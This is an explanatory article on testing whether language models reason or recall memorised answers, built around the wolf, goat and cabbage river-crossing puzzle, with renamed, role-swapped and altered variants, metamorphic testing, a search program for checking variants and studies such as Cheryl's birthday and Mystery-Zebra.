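# Testing whether a language model understands a puzzle: renaming, translation and logically equivalent rewording

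## The river-crossing puzzle and three ways a model could solve it

The wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle is a river-crossing problem more than a thousand years old. People who study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use changed versions of it to test whether a model follows the rules in its prompt or repeats the answer to a puzzle it has met before. An early trial dates from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. On the forum Hacker News, a user called Imnimo described a version with a lion in place of the wolf. The boat held the traveller and one item, and the traveller could not leave the lion alone with either the cabbage or the goat. GPT-4 took the goat across first, which left the lion alone with the cabbage. When Imnimo pointed out the mistake, GPT-4 gave the same plan again.

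GPT-4 has long since been replaced by other models, and one user's prompt was not much of an experiment. But Imnimo raised a doubt that still applies to any result of this kind. GPT-4 may have been able to reason but been misled by a memorised solution, or it may have had only the memorised solution. The lion answer alone is consistent with both explanations. In *GPT-4 Can’t Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) examined the model's answers to 21 reasoning problems in the same year and was highly sceptical that it could reason, although he granted that it was a very substantial improvement on its predecessor.

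### The puzzle and its solution

In the usual modern form of the puzzle, a farmer has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds the farmer and only one of the three. Without the farmer there, the wolf will eat the goat and the goat will eat the cabbage. The task is to find an order of crossings in which nothing gets eaten.

The oldest known version of the river-crossing puzzle is problem 18 in *Propositiones ad Acuendos Juvenes* ("Propositions for Sharpening Youths"), a Latin collection of 53 exercises. Efimova's *River Crossing Problems* (2018) dates the collection to about 800. It is traditionally attributed to Alcuin of York, a scholar at Charlemagne's court, but Burkholder's translation with commentary, *Alcuin of York's "Propositiones ad Acuendos Juvenes"*, treats the attribution as tentative.

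In the medieval wording, a man must bring a wolf, a she-goat and a load of cabbage across the river unharmed, with no mention of who eats whom. This matters for testing because anyone who knows what wolves and goats eat can infer the missing rules from the names and solve the puzzle.

Mathematicians and computer scientists treat the puzzle as a search through arrangements. The farmer, the wolf, the goat and the cabbage can each be on either bank, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 arrangements. Six of them break a rule. With the farmer on the far bank, trouble follows if the near bank holds wolf and goat, or goat and cabbage, or all three, and the same three groups cause trouble on the far bank when the farmer is on the near one. That leaves ten legal arrangements. *Connections to Math*, a set of notes on river-crossing puzzles, draws them as a graph, with a line between any two that one boat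 trip connects, and finds two shortest routes from start to finish, each of seven crossings. Here is the one in the medieval solution:

| Crossing | In the boat | Near bank afterwards | Far bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (over) | farmer, goat | wolf, cabbage | farmer, goat |
| 2 (back) | farmer | farmer, wolf, cabbage | goat |
| 3 (over) | farmer, wolf | cabbage | farmer, wolf, goat |
| 4 (back) | farmer, goat | farmer, goat, cabbage | wolf |
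| 5 (over) | farmer, cabbage | goat | farmer, wolf, cabbage |
| 6 (back) | farmer | farmer, goat | wolf, cabbage |
| 7 (over) | farmer, goat | nothing | everyone |

The other route swaps the wolf and the cabbage at crossings 3 and 5. People tend to get stuck at crossing 4, because it requires bringing the goat back after it has already reached the far side.

The goat has to go first because it is in both conflicts. The farmer has four possible opening moves, and computer scientists at Rutgers University write out where each one leads. If the farmer crosses alone, all three stay behind together. Taking the wolf leaves the goat with the cabbage, and taking the cabbage leaves the wolf with the goat. Only taking the goat leaves a harmless pair, the wolf and the cabbage.

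Call a set of objects a cover if it contains at least one member of every forbidden pair, and let τ be the size of the smallest cover. *Connections to Math* states that, in general, the smallest boat that works has room for either τ or τ + 1 objects besides the farmer. In the original puzzle the goat alone is a cover, so τ is 1, and a boat with room for one object is enough. In Imnimo's version the lion is the cover. In the correct plan, the farmer takes the lion over, returns for the goat, brings the lion back, takes the cabbage over and finally returns for the lion. The first crossing leaves the goat alone with the cabbage, which the prompt allows even though real goats eat cabbage.

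A computer can solve river-crossing puzzles by breadth-first search, and *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) describes the procedure. The program lists every legal arrangement one crossing away from the start. It drops any it has already seen, then does the same from each new one, recording the moves that led there. The first sequence of moves to reach the goal is a shortest solution. On the original puzzle, the search finds one new arrangement after the first crossing, one after the second, then two, two, one, one and one. With the starting arrangement that makes ten, which is every legal arrangement. A person could do this search by hand, so the size of the puzzle does not explain why a model fails on it.

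### What a language model brings to it

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, adjusting the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. They then train it further to give useful replies. To answer a question, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

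Training a model to predict the next word doesn't determine how it makes the prediction. A model can produce the same correct word after "first the farmer takes the" because that sentence appeared many times in its training text or because it internally computes who is on which bank.

A language model has encountered this puzzle many times. It is standard course material. Minnesota State University Moorhead's *Fall 2010 Math 310 Miniproject for Chapter 9, Section 4* (2010) required students to list the allowable states and find two different seven-crossing solutions. The University of Hamburg's *man-wolf-goat-cabbage problem*, an online demonstration based on an idea from a classic textbook on automata, covers every possible sequence of boat trips, including the infinitely many that contain useless loops. *Alcuinundrums* (Porck, 2016) mentions several internet games built on the puzzle. Versions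 with a fox, a hen and a sack of grain also circulate, and the solution very often appears a few lines below the question.

Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data contains a test item or its answer. Outsiders can seldom inspect that data, so they usually have to infer contamination in any particular model, though the inference is safe here. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, answered correctly when DailyAI (2024) pasted in Wikipedia's wording of the puzzle. The article said that the Wikipedia page "was almost certainly in its training data".

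Test designers can guard against contamination by keeping new problems private. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) did this with *GIM*, a set of 820 test problems from Meta, until they had tested the models in their ranking. They then published 615 problems and held back 205, so that if a later model does much better on the published problems than on the private ones, testers will suspect contamination. The river-crossing puzzle has circulated since the time of Charlemagne, so testers cannot keep it private, but they can change it. One *GIM* problem is a wolf, goat and cabbage crossing with weight limits that rule out the textbook solution. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* applies a similar idea to training. Its river-crossing data include positions with some passengers already across, so that a model has to learn the rules of movement and cannot rely on one fixed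 sequence of moves from one starting position.

Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out long working before answering. A model that replies directly has to commit to "take the goat" or "take the lion" in its first few words, whereas a model in reasoning mode can first write down who is on each bank after every crossing, check this against the rules, and start again if it finds a violation. The gain on hard problems is large. Patel and colleagues measured Google's Gemma 4 31B at −0.85 on their ability scale with reasoning switched off and at +0.17 with a medium amount of it. The scale is in log-odds, so a gain of one point raises an expected score of 50% to about 73% on a problem of unit slope. They also found that each further increase in reasoning improved ability by less than the one before. These figures cover all their problems, not just river crossings.

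A model in reasoning mode can use its written working to work out an answer, but it can also use it to recite the famous solution. *kimi cabbage*, by the GitHub user sixhobbits, records a small example with elements of both. The question was only how to get a cabbage and a goat across a river. The model's working first identified the classic puzzle and listed the wolf, the one-item boat, the eating and the several trips. It then noted that the question had no wolf. The question didn't mention a boat or eating either; the model had added those from the classic puzzle. This is one informal transcript, and a model's written working may not faithfully record the computation that produced the answer. Still, it shows that a model can recognise a puzzle first and check the details second within a single reply.

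### Recall, template matching and derivation

Recall means reproducing an answer stored from training. On the original puzzle, the words "wolf", "goat", "cabbage" and "boat" are enough to trigger the seven crossings. The model doesn't use the rules in the prompt, so it would give the same answer if the tester deleted them.

Template matching means recognising a kind of puzzle and applying its known solution pattern to new names or numbers. The pattern here is roughly: take the troublesome item (the one that can't be left with either of the others) across, come back alone, take a second item across, bring the troublesome one back, take the third across, come back alone, and take the troublesome one across again. A model that does this can solve the puzzle with a fox, a hen and some grain even if that trio never appeared in its training data, provided it treats the hen as the troublesome item.

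Reusing a solution template is legitimate when two puzzles share their logic. Efimova proves one such link between two relatives of the wolf puzzle. In the first, three couples cross a river and no wife may be with other men unless her husband is there. In the second, cannibals may never outnumber missionaries. Any solution for the couples also solves the second puzzle if we ignore who is married to whom and replace each wife with a cannibal and each husband with a missionary. The reverse direction needs more care, because the solver has to decide at each step which particular people are in the boat. A template saves work only to the extent that the puzzles match exactly, and the solver still has to check the match.

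Derivation means working out the answer from the rules stated in the prompt. Breadth-first search is one way to do this. *CP-Agent* (2025) describes another, using an AI agent, which is a model that can write and run programs. The agent turned the wolf puzzle into a list of constraints. It gave the wolf, the goat, the cabbage and the boat each a position, shore 0 or shore 1, at eight points in time. Everything starts on shore 0 and ends on shore 1. The boat crosses at every step with at most one item, and an item moves only when the boat does. Two safety conditions require the boat to be present whenever the wolf and the goat are on the same shore, and whenever the goat and the cabbage are. A solving program then found a valid sequence on the first attempt. If the safety conditions had instead paired the lion with the cabbage and the lion with the goat, the same program would have sent the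 lion first.

Even so, *CP-Agent* does not prove that the model behind the agent derived anything. The solver derives the answer from a list of constraints, and the model may have memorized that list, since formal versions of this puzzle are also taught in courses.

On the original puzzle, a model that recalls the answer, one that fills in a template and one that derives the answer will all print the same seven crossings, or the equally good version with the wolf and the cabbage exchanged. A correct answer therefore doesn't show which method the model used. On the lion prompt, a model that recalls will move the goat first, while one that derives will move the lion first. A model that fills in a template could do either. If it fills the slots by type of creature, it will put the lion in the wolf's place and move the goat. If it fills them by finding the item named in both rules, it will move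 the lion. This second procedure is close to derivation, and the border between the two is not sharp. People can make the same mistake as the models. Some readers of the Hacker News thread thought at first that GPT-4 had got it right, because they had skimmed the rules and recognised the riddle.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) shows how far success on familiar items can overstate a model's ability. It tested nine models on genuine riddles and on look-alikes, which are questions in riddle form that call for a plain, literal answer. The models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the look-alikes. Recall may explain some of that difference, since the genuine riddles were probably in the training data and the look-alikes were not. But every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro also approached more than a third of the look-alikes with the inventive reasoning that genuine riddles call for. This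 resembles template matching triggered by the question's format, and the score on genuine riddles alone would not have revealed it or the possible recall.

In tests like these, a model can be said to understand the puzzle to the extent that its answers follow the stated rules rather than the familiar wording. By that measure, GPT-4 did not understand the lion puzzle in Imnimo's test, though it might have done better with a different prompt. Some philosophers require more for understanding, for instance that the model's words connect with real wolves and rivers, or that there is someone there to grasp what they mean. Even a model that followed the rules in every version of the puzzle might not meet those requirements.

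## Choosing the puzzle and planning the comparisons

A tester has to know what the rules in a prompt imply to judge whether a model's answer follows them. So before writing each variant, the tester works out how its correct answer relates to the published answer to the base puzzle, which here is the wolf, goat and cabbage crossing.

### How the correct answer should change

A translation doesn't change the correct moves, so the farmer still takes the goat first. A role swap keeps the names but switches the roles of two of them, which changes the correct moves. For example, if the forbidden pairs are now wolf and cabbage, and cabbage and goat, the cabbage is in both conflicts, and the solution is the published one with "goat" and "cabbage" exchanged throughout. (Imnimo's lion prompt was also a role swap, with one new name.) An altered puzzle stays close to the original wording but changes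 the logic. If the boat has room for two items, the farmer can take the wolf and the cabbage over, come back alone and fetch the goat, in three crossings instead of seven.

A model that recites the published solution solves the translated puzzle, breaks a rule on the first crossing when the roles are swapped, and makes four unnecessary crossings in the altered puzzle. The last answer still follows the rules, so the tester can mark it wrong only if the prompt asks for the fewest crossings.

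*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that models could sometimes answer maths problems correctly with none of their written working available. To test whether this came from hidden reasoning or memory, it used small edits that changed a question's meaning and answer, and paraphrases that preserved both. A model that relies on memory should tend to repeat its old answer when the meaning changes, and may fail on a paraphrase. A model that reasons should change its answer when the meaning changes and keep it when the question is only paraphrased.

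The idea of testing a system by the relation between its answers comes from software engineering. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) is about programs whose output is hard to check, such as one that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network nobody can easily confirm that the path is the shortest, but if every link works in both directions, the distance from *a* to *c* must equal the distance from *c* to *a*. If the program gives two different distances, the tester knows it has a fault without knowing the right answer. The two paths may differ, since there can be several shortest ones.

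Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the general form of the rule: if the inputs are related in a certain way, the outputs must also be related in a certain way. They collected 191 such rules for language tasks from 44 papers, and under most of them the outputs should either match or differ. A role swap allows a more exact prediction. Write *f*(*x*) for the model's answer to prompt *x*, and *s* for swapping "goat" and "cabbage" wherever they occur. If the puzzle had only one solution, a model that follows the puzzle's rules would satisfy *f*(*s*(*x*)) = *s*(*f*(*x*)), meaning that swapping the words in the question swaps them in the answer. Because the puzzle has two shortest solutions, the equation applies to the whole set of correct answers.

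Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought both kinds of prediction into the field in *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language systems. They call it an invariance test when an edit should not change the output, and a directional expectation test when the output should change in a known way. They tried both on Google's commercial tool for rating the sentiment of a text. Switching place names, which should make no difference, changed the rating in 20.8% of cases. Adding a negative phrase such as "You are lame." made the rating noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases. Translating a puzzle is an invariance test, while swapping roles or altering the puzzle is a directional expectation test.

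Contrast sets are even more similar to altered puzzles. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) edited items from ten existing test collections by hand, changing as little as possible but usually enough to change the right answer. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items. Two of their recommendations also apply to altered puzzles. They advise testers to write the edits without watching how a particular model responds, so that the set isn't skewed towards that model's quirks, and to report how often a model gets every item in a group right, which they call contrast consistency. They acknowledge that a failure shows that the model's behaviour departs from the correct rule, but a perfect score cannot confirm that it matches the rule, because nobody can write every possible edit.

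### Two wordings crossed with two logics

Suppose a model fails an altered puzzle. The familiar wording may have thrown it, or it may be unable to do the new logic in any wording. To separate these explanations the tester needs the new logic in fresh wording as well, and a full plan has four cells:

| | Original logic | Changed logic |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar wording** | Farmer, wolf, goat and cabbage; the boat holds one item | The same text, but the boat holds two |
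| **Fresh wording** | A courier takes three flasks to another floor; the lift holds the courier and one flask, and two of the pairs react if left alone | The same text, but the lift holds two flasks |

The base puzzle, top left, shows whether the model can produce the published answer. If it can't, there is little reason to attribute mistakes in the other cells to memory, although a tester can also check whether the model can continue the puzzle's text word for word. The courier puzzle, below it, shows how much of the model's success remains when the wording no longer suggests the answer. In the top right cell, the published answer conflicts with the stated rules. The bottom right cell shows whether the model can solve the puzzle with the changed logic when nothing in the text suggests the old solution.

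*The Riddle Riddle*, with its genuine riddles and literal look-alikes, has only the top row. Fascendini and colleagues also tested 100 adults, who got 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the look-alikes right, the reverse of the models' pattern. This is good evidence that the look-alikes were fair and not especially hard. It doesn't show that the models, which ran without a reasoning mode, could have answered the same plain questions outside the riddle format.

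Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, filled three of the cells. They took well-known puzzles and made them trivial with the smallest edits they could. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver has to decide whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some work. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they easily can, because the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. For 64 of the puzzles, they also moved the easy version into a new setting. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch clubs.

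OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 77% on those 64 originals, 50% on the easy versions in familiar wording and 59% on the easy versions in fresh wording. All nine models did better on the fresh version than on the familiar one, so the old wording probably did some of the damage. (It did not always do much. OpenAI's later o3 scored 73%, 75% and 80%.) But Malek and colleagues did not test the original logic in fresh wording. They had used two language models to produce the rewrites, which they then checked, and rewriting might simply have made the questions clearer. The comparison that would settle this is

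(fresh changed − familiar changed) − (fresh original − familiar original).

For o1, the first bracket is 59 − 50 = 9 points, and the second is unknown. If rewriting the originals had also raised its score by 9 points, clearer text could explain the whole effect. If rewriting them had lowered its score, the familiar wording would be helping where the published answer is right and hurting where it is wrong, as expected if o1 is recalling the answer.

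*Beyond Memorization* (2026) uses all four cells. Its puzzles are about what people can work out from what others know, such as Muddy Children, in which each child can see every forehead except their own. It compares the classic stories with new ones about a safety inspection, a health screening, the Olympic Games and a singing contest. In the changed logic, each person sees only some of the others. This makes the puzzles harder, whereas Malek and colleagues made theirs easier. Either change works, provided the tester makes the same one in both rows.

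The two rows also need to match in everything but wording, which is harder to guarantee. *IsoSci* (2026), a collection of paired science problems that share their reasoning but come from different fields, had a language model rate every pair from 1 to 5 on four points: whether the logic is equivalent, whether the two problems draw on separate knowledge, whether they are equally difficult, and whether each contains all the information it needs. For river crossings, a program can check the logic but not whether three flasks are harder to keep track of than a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, so it is better to write several new stories than to rely on one.

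A role swap falls slightly outside this grid. It has the same abstract logic as the base puzzle, with one item in conflict with the other two, so harder logic can't explain a failure. A version that keeps the original logic but uses new wording is a sufficient control.

### Choosing a difficulty

Testers learn little from a comparison if the scores can't rise or fall much. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test of six models with reasoning off and on. With reasoning off, they correctly counted the letter r in "raspberry" 81.8% of the time, but the letter w in the invented word "waspbewwy" only 53.0% of the time. With reasoning on, they scored 100% and 96.8%. Two of the six, both Claude models, had perfect scores in both settings, so the comparison could not reveal any difference for them.

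A base puzzle is equally uninformative if the model never solves it or if no solution exists. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found unsolvable puzzles among the river crossings in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025).

A perfect score on the base puzzle alone is less of a problem, because the model's score can still drop on the variants. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with different answers. The leading models were close to perfect on the classics but scored much lower on the variants. If a model gets the variants right as well, a three-item crossing may simply be too easy for it, in which case the tester needs a bigger one.

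For *Exploring the Limitations of LLMs Logical Reasoning Capabilities*, Scholz (2025) wrote a program that generates another kind of puzzle, in which some people always lie and others always tell the truth. The difficulty depends on how many people there are and how many of them each statement refers to. Names, labels and places vary separately. Across this range, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy halved, while that of the two reasoning models fell only a little.

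For river crossings the corresponding controls are the conflicts and the size of the boat. Draw a dot for each item and a line between any two that the farmer can't leave alone together. This is the conflict graph. Its *vertex cover number* is τ, the size of the smallest cover. Its *Alcuin number* is the smallest number of places, not counting the farmer's, that a boat needs for the puzzle to have a solution. In *The Alcuin number of a graph* (2012), Csorba, Hurkens and Woeginger give a short proof of the rule that it is always τ or τ + 1:

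- On the first crossing the farmer leaves some items behind with no one to watch them, so no two of those can conflict. The items in the boat must therefore include one from every forbidden pair, which takes at least τ places.
- With τ + 1 places the farmer can keep a smallest cover in the boat the whole time and use the spare place to ferry everything else across, one item at a time.

Deciding which of the two values applies is computationally hard for large graphs in general, but not for some special families. One such family is connected graphs with no cycles. In this family, the boat needs τ + 1 places if the graph is a star with three or more arms, meaning that one item conflicts with at least three others that don't conflict among themselves. Otherwise, τ places are enough. The wolf puzzle is a star with two arms, so the boat needs one place. If there were a second vegetable that the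 goat would eat, the star would have three arms and the boat would need two places.

In a puzzle with five items, A to E, where each conflicts only with its neighbours in the alphabet, the forbidden pairs are AB, BC, CD and DE. No single item is in all four pairs, but B and D together cover them, so τ is 2. The graph is connected, has no cycles and is not a star, so the Alcuin number is also 2. A one-place boat makes the puzzle impossible. A three-place boat makes it very easy, because you can take A, B and D over, bring A back, then take A, C and E.

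With two places in the boat, the shortest solution has seven crossings. The first load has to be B and D, since no other pair includes an item from every conflict. Csorba and colleagues point out that a valid plan remains valid when it is reversed and the banks are swapped, so the last load must be B and D too. A, C and E have to cross in between, which takes at least two more outward trips, so the plan needs at least four trips out and three back.

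The table gives one such solution, and next to it a solution for the same puzzle with a fifth forbidden pair, BD:

| Crossing | Four conflicts: in the boat | Far bank afterwards | Five conflicts: in the boat | Far bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (over) | B, D | B, D | B, D | B, D |
| 2 (back) | farmer only | B, D | D | B |
| 3 (over) | A, C | A, B, C, D | C, E | B, C, E |
| 4 (back) | B, D | A, C | B | C, E |
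| 5 (over) | E | A, C, E | A, D | A, C, D, E |
| 6 (back) | farmer only | A, C, E | D | A, C, E |
| 7 (over) | B, D | everything | B, D | everything |

The solution to the four-conflict puzzle follows the same pattern as the old one, with B and D together acting as the goat, A and C as the wolf, and E as the cabbage. A model that spots this grouping could therefore solve the larger puzzle by template matching. The extra rule prevents this, because the farmer can no longer leave B and D on the far bank and go back alone. The boat and the number of crossings are the same as before, but the solver has to separate B and D. This small change does more to distinguish template matching from derivation than adding several passengers would.

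Extra passengers make a puzzle longer. Csorba and colleagues prove that if *n* items can get across at all, they can do it in at most 2*n* + 1 crossings. The wolf puzzle, with three items and seven crossings, is at this limit. Adding two passengers that conflict with nothing raises the total to eleven crossings in the same one-place boat, which takes more bookkeeping but no new idea. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a different source of difficulty, the many boatloads that look possible but are unsafe. A tester who changes length and conflicts at once won't know which of them caused a drop in performance.

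A newly generated river-crossing puzzle also has no published answer for a model to recall. It can test template matching and derivation, but the familiar-wording row of the plan still needs the wolf puzzle or one equally famous.

### Checking each variant by program

Puzzles like these are easy to get wrong by hand, and a short program can catch most of the mistakes. The program below uses a breadth-first search that keeps every shortest route instead of stopping at the first. It takes as input the items, the forbidden pairs and the number of places in the boat.

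```
function shortest_solutions(items, conflicts, places):
    start = (near bank: all items, farmer: near)
    goal  = (near bank: empty,     farmer: far)
    routes[start] = [ empty route ]
    seen = {start}
    frontier = {start}

    while frontier is not empty and goal is not in seen:
        next = {}
        for each state in frontier:
            here = items on the farmer's bank
            for each load from here of 0 to `places` items:
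                if (here without load) contains a conflict:
                    skip this load
                new = state after farmer and load cross
                if new is in seen:
                    skip this load
                add new to next
                for each route in routes[state]:
                    add (route followed by load) to routes[new]
        seen = seen together with next
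        frontier = next

    if goal is in seen: return routes[goal]
    otherwise:          return "no solution"
```

The program only has to check the bank that the farmer is leaving. The other bank passed the same check when the farmer last left it, and the farmer supervises any items in the boat. Some river-crossing puzzles need more checks. *The Illusion of Thinking* uses one in which the passengers are actors and their agents, there is no farmer, and the safety rule also applies inside the boat. A program for that puzzle would also have to check each boatload and rule out an empty boat.

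The search returns the two known routes for the wolf puzzle. The five-item crossing with a two-place boat has 40 shortest routes when there are four conflicts and 10 when there are five. Marking answers against a single stored solution will therefore reject many correct ones.

A tester can also use the lists to check that each variant does what the plan requires. For a translation or a retelling, the list should match the base puzzle's once the names are matched up. For a role swap, exchanging the two names in the base puzzle's list should produce the new list, and the two lists should differ. Exchanging the wolf and the cabbage does not meet the second condition, because it leaves the forbidden pairs and the correct moves unchanged. For an altered puzzle, neither published route should appear in the list.

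The program cannot check whether the prompt expresses the same rules as the list of conflicts. Cho and colleagues inspected 937 apparent failures by hand and found that many were false alarms. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reworded a puzzle whenever a model found a logically valid answer they had not intended. A sensible precaution is to give the finished prompt to someone who has not seen the conflict list, ask them to write down the forbidden pairs and the size of the boat, and run the program on what they write.

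## Changing the names and the story

The simplest way to move the river-crossing puzzle away from its famous wording is to rename what goes in the boat. A tester can go further by swapping the animals' roles, using nonsense words, or removing the river. In all four cases the logic stays the same, with three things to move, room for one at a time, and one thing that conflicts with both others.

### Four versions of the crossing

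New names change the least:

> A farmer has to get a lynx, a hare and a lettuce across a river. The boat holds the farmer and one of the three. If the farmer isn't there, the lynx will eat the hare and the hare will eat the lettuce. How can the farmer get all three across?

The farmer must take the hare across first. A model that only recalls the published text will write about a goat, which isn't in the puzzle. Template matching gives the right answer, because the hare takes the goat's place whether the model matches by kind of animal or by the rules. So does derivation. Success here therefore rules out little except word-for-word recall. It also doesn't show that the model used the stated rules, since it could infer them from what lynxes and hares eat. A tester can prevent this by choosing three things that pose no natural threat to one another, such as a lamp, a drum and a rug, and forbidding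 the farmer to leave two of the three possible pairs alone.

For the role swap, here is the earlier example, with the cabbage in both conflicts, written out in full:

> A farmer has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The boat holds the farmer and one of the three. The farmer must not leave the wolf alone with the cabbage, or the cabbage alone with the goat. How can the farmer get all three across?

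The cabbage has to go first, but a model that repeats the published answer moves the goat first. So does a model that fills in the puzzle's template according to the kind of creature.

Real wolves eat goats, not cabbage, so a model might treat the first rule as a slip and solve the puzzle that the user seems to have meant. Even with no memory of the puzzle, knowing what the animals eat would suggest moving the goat first. Imnimo's lion prompt had the same weakness, since lions don't eat cabbage either. One remedy is to replace the cabbage with a sheep and let the wolf eat either the sheep or the goat. The rules then match what real animals eat, and the wolf has to cross first. The published answer still fails, because moving the goat first leaves the wolf with the sheep. If a model solves this version but not the one with the cabbage, the odd rule is the more likely cause, although removing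 the cabbage also makes the puzzle a little less familiar.

Invented words take away what the model knows about the animals:

> A farmer has to get a blurple, a mantiple and a hoje across a river. The boat holds the farmer and one of the three. The farmer must not leave the blurple alone with the hoje, or the hoje alone with the mantiple. How can the farmer get all three across?

The farmer has to take the hoje across first, because both rules mention it. A model can still recognise the puzzle from the river and the boat, but the made-up names don't show which item corresponds to the goat, so it has to work that out from the rules. It might instead choose by position, since the goat usually comes second in the list. Listing the mantiple second and the hoje third exposes that mistake, because taking the mantiple first leaves the blurple with the hoje, which the rules forbid.

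A retelling drops the river, the boat and the animals:

> A teacher has to bring three children, Ida, Omar and Lena, from the classroom to the gym. The teacher can walk with only one child at a time, and no child may walk alone. Without the teacher in the room, Ida and Lena will fight, and so will Lena and Omar. How can the teacher get all three to the gym?

In the solution, Lena goes first. The wording should not prompt a model to recite the seven-crossing solution, but the model may still recognize the river puzzle. The new version needs a rule that no child may walk alone, which the original doesn't need because readers already know that a cabbage can't row. Every new setting creates loopholes like this, and the tester has to close them without making the puzzle longer or clearer. Writing "Lena fights with everyone", for example, would give away that Lena has to go first.

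The table shows what each method would move first:

| Method | New names | Role swap | Invented words | Retelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the published answer | goat (not in the puzzle) | goat | goat (not in the puzzle) | nothing to trigger it |
| Template filled by kind of creature | hare | goat | no basis for a choice | no basis for a choice |
| Template filled by place in the list | hare | goat | mantiple | Omar |
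| Template filled from the rules | hare | cabbage | hoje | Lena |
| Derivation | hare | cabbage | hoje | Lena |

The bottom two rows are identical, so these versions can't be used to distinguish a model that derives the answer from one that fills in the template correctly. Distinguishing them requires a puzzle the template doesn't fit, such as the five-item crossing in which B and D also conflict.

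### What unfamiliar words cost

A model can do worse after a renaming even if it never memorised the original puzzle. Language models read text in tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. "Goat" is usually one token, while "mantiple" is probably several, and the model has to reproduce those tokens in the right order every time it uses the name.

*Lomekwi* (2026), a study of how AI agents discover tools in an artificial world, shows that renaming objects can itself cause failures. It compared several sets of made-up names, with 40 runs of Claude Opus for each set in otherwise identical worlds. One set was so hard to track that the model misremembered what it was holding, tried to use objects that didn't exist, and solved none of the 40. With pronounceable nonsense words such as "mifkand" and "skond", it solved 24. But these words sounded like names from a fantasy game, and the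 model made up magical objects and a hint to match that were not in the world.

Testers therefore choose their invented words carefully. *DERELAB* (2026), which tests reasoning about rules that have exceptions, generates them with a program trained on the letter patterns of real words. It discards any that are English words, repeat characters, or are unpronounceable. A filter for English would not have caught "hoje", which is Portuguese for "today".

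The effect of new names can be measured directly on tasks that a model has never seen. *ALIAS* (2026) tested how well models write formal specifications of computer systems under the original names and under new ones. On unseen tasks, the new names lowered correctness by 4.9 points for a Qwen model and 1.3 points for a Gemma model. *ALIAS* also deliberately trained models on some of the tasks, which raised the probability they gave to the reference answers. Renaming removed only about half of that increase. A renamed puzzle can therefore be harder for reasons unrelated to memory, while the model still benefits from some of what it memorised, so the size of a drop doesn't measure how much the model had memorised.

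### Famous puzzles under new names

In January 2024 the Bank for International Settlements published a small experiment in which GPT-4 showed visible signs of recall. Perez-Cruz and Shin (2024), in *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models*, gave it Cheryl's birthday, a logic puzzle that went viral in 2015. The birthday is one of ten dates: 15, 16 or 19 May; 17 or 18 June; 14 or 16 July; 14, 15 or 17 August. Cheryl tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day. Albert says that he doesn't know the date but is sure that Bernard doesn't either. Bernard replies that he now knows it, and Albert says that now he does too.

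Albert's first remark rules out May and June, because each has a day that appears only once on the list (19 May and 18 June), and Bernard would have known the date at once if he had been told that day. Bernard's reply rules out the 14th, which is still possible in two months. Albert's last remark rules out August, which still has two possible dates, and leaves 16 July.

GPT-4 solved the original wording in three out of three sessions. Perez-Cruz and Shin then kept the days but changed the months to October, January, April and December, and renamed Cheryl, Albert and Bernard as Jonnie, John and Jon. The correct answer became 16 April. GPT-4 gave a wrong date in two of three sessions, and in the third it reached 16 April through faulty reasoning. In both sessions with a wrong date, it also mentioned May and June, which were not in the prompt.

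The words "May" and "June" are better evidence of recall than the wrong dates. Each wording was tested in only three sessions, and Jonnie, John and Jon are much easier to mix up than Cheryl, Albert and Bernard, so the new version may have been harder for anyone to follow. But confusing names don't explain why May and June appeared in an answer about October and January. Perez-Cruz and Shin say in their *Online annex for "Testing the cognitive limits of large language models"* that they did not try asking GPT-4 to work step by step, which might have helped it. They also expected their bulletin to end up in later models' training data, so the Jonnie version is no longer a safe test for those models either.

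Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, varied how much they renamed in the Zebra and Einstein puzzles, two well-known logic grids in which clues like "the dog-owner drinks coffee" determine which pet, drink and so on belongs in each of five positions. Their test, Mystery-Zebra, replaced one to five of the five categories, for example turning drinks into hobbies, without changing the logic of any clue. Another version kept the categories and replaced each item with one of the same sort, such as azure for yellow. Random guessing fills in a fifth of the grid correctly.

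GPT-4o was almost perfect on the original Einstein puzzle, but its score fell as more categories changed, and with all five replaced it was close to guessing. DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model, held up until two categories had changed and then declined as well. GPT-4o also fell to near chance on the version with azure in place of yellow, even though the categories were unchanged, which suggests that its success depended on the exact words. The replacements were ordinary words, and the drop was far larger than the few points that *ALIAS* found for unfamiliar names on other tasks, so recall is the best explanation of GPT-4o's results. R1 stayed clearly above chance on the azure version, so it must have relied on more than recall.

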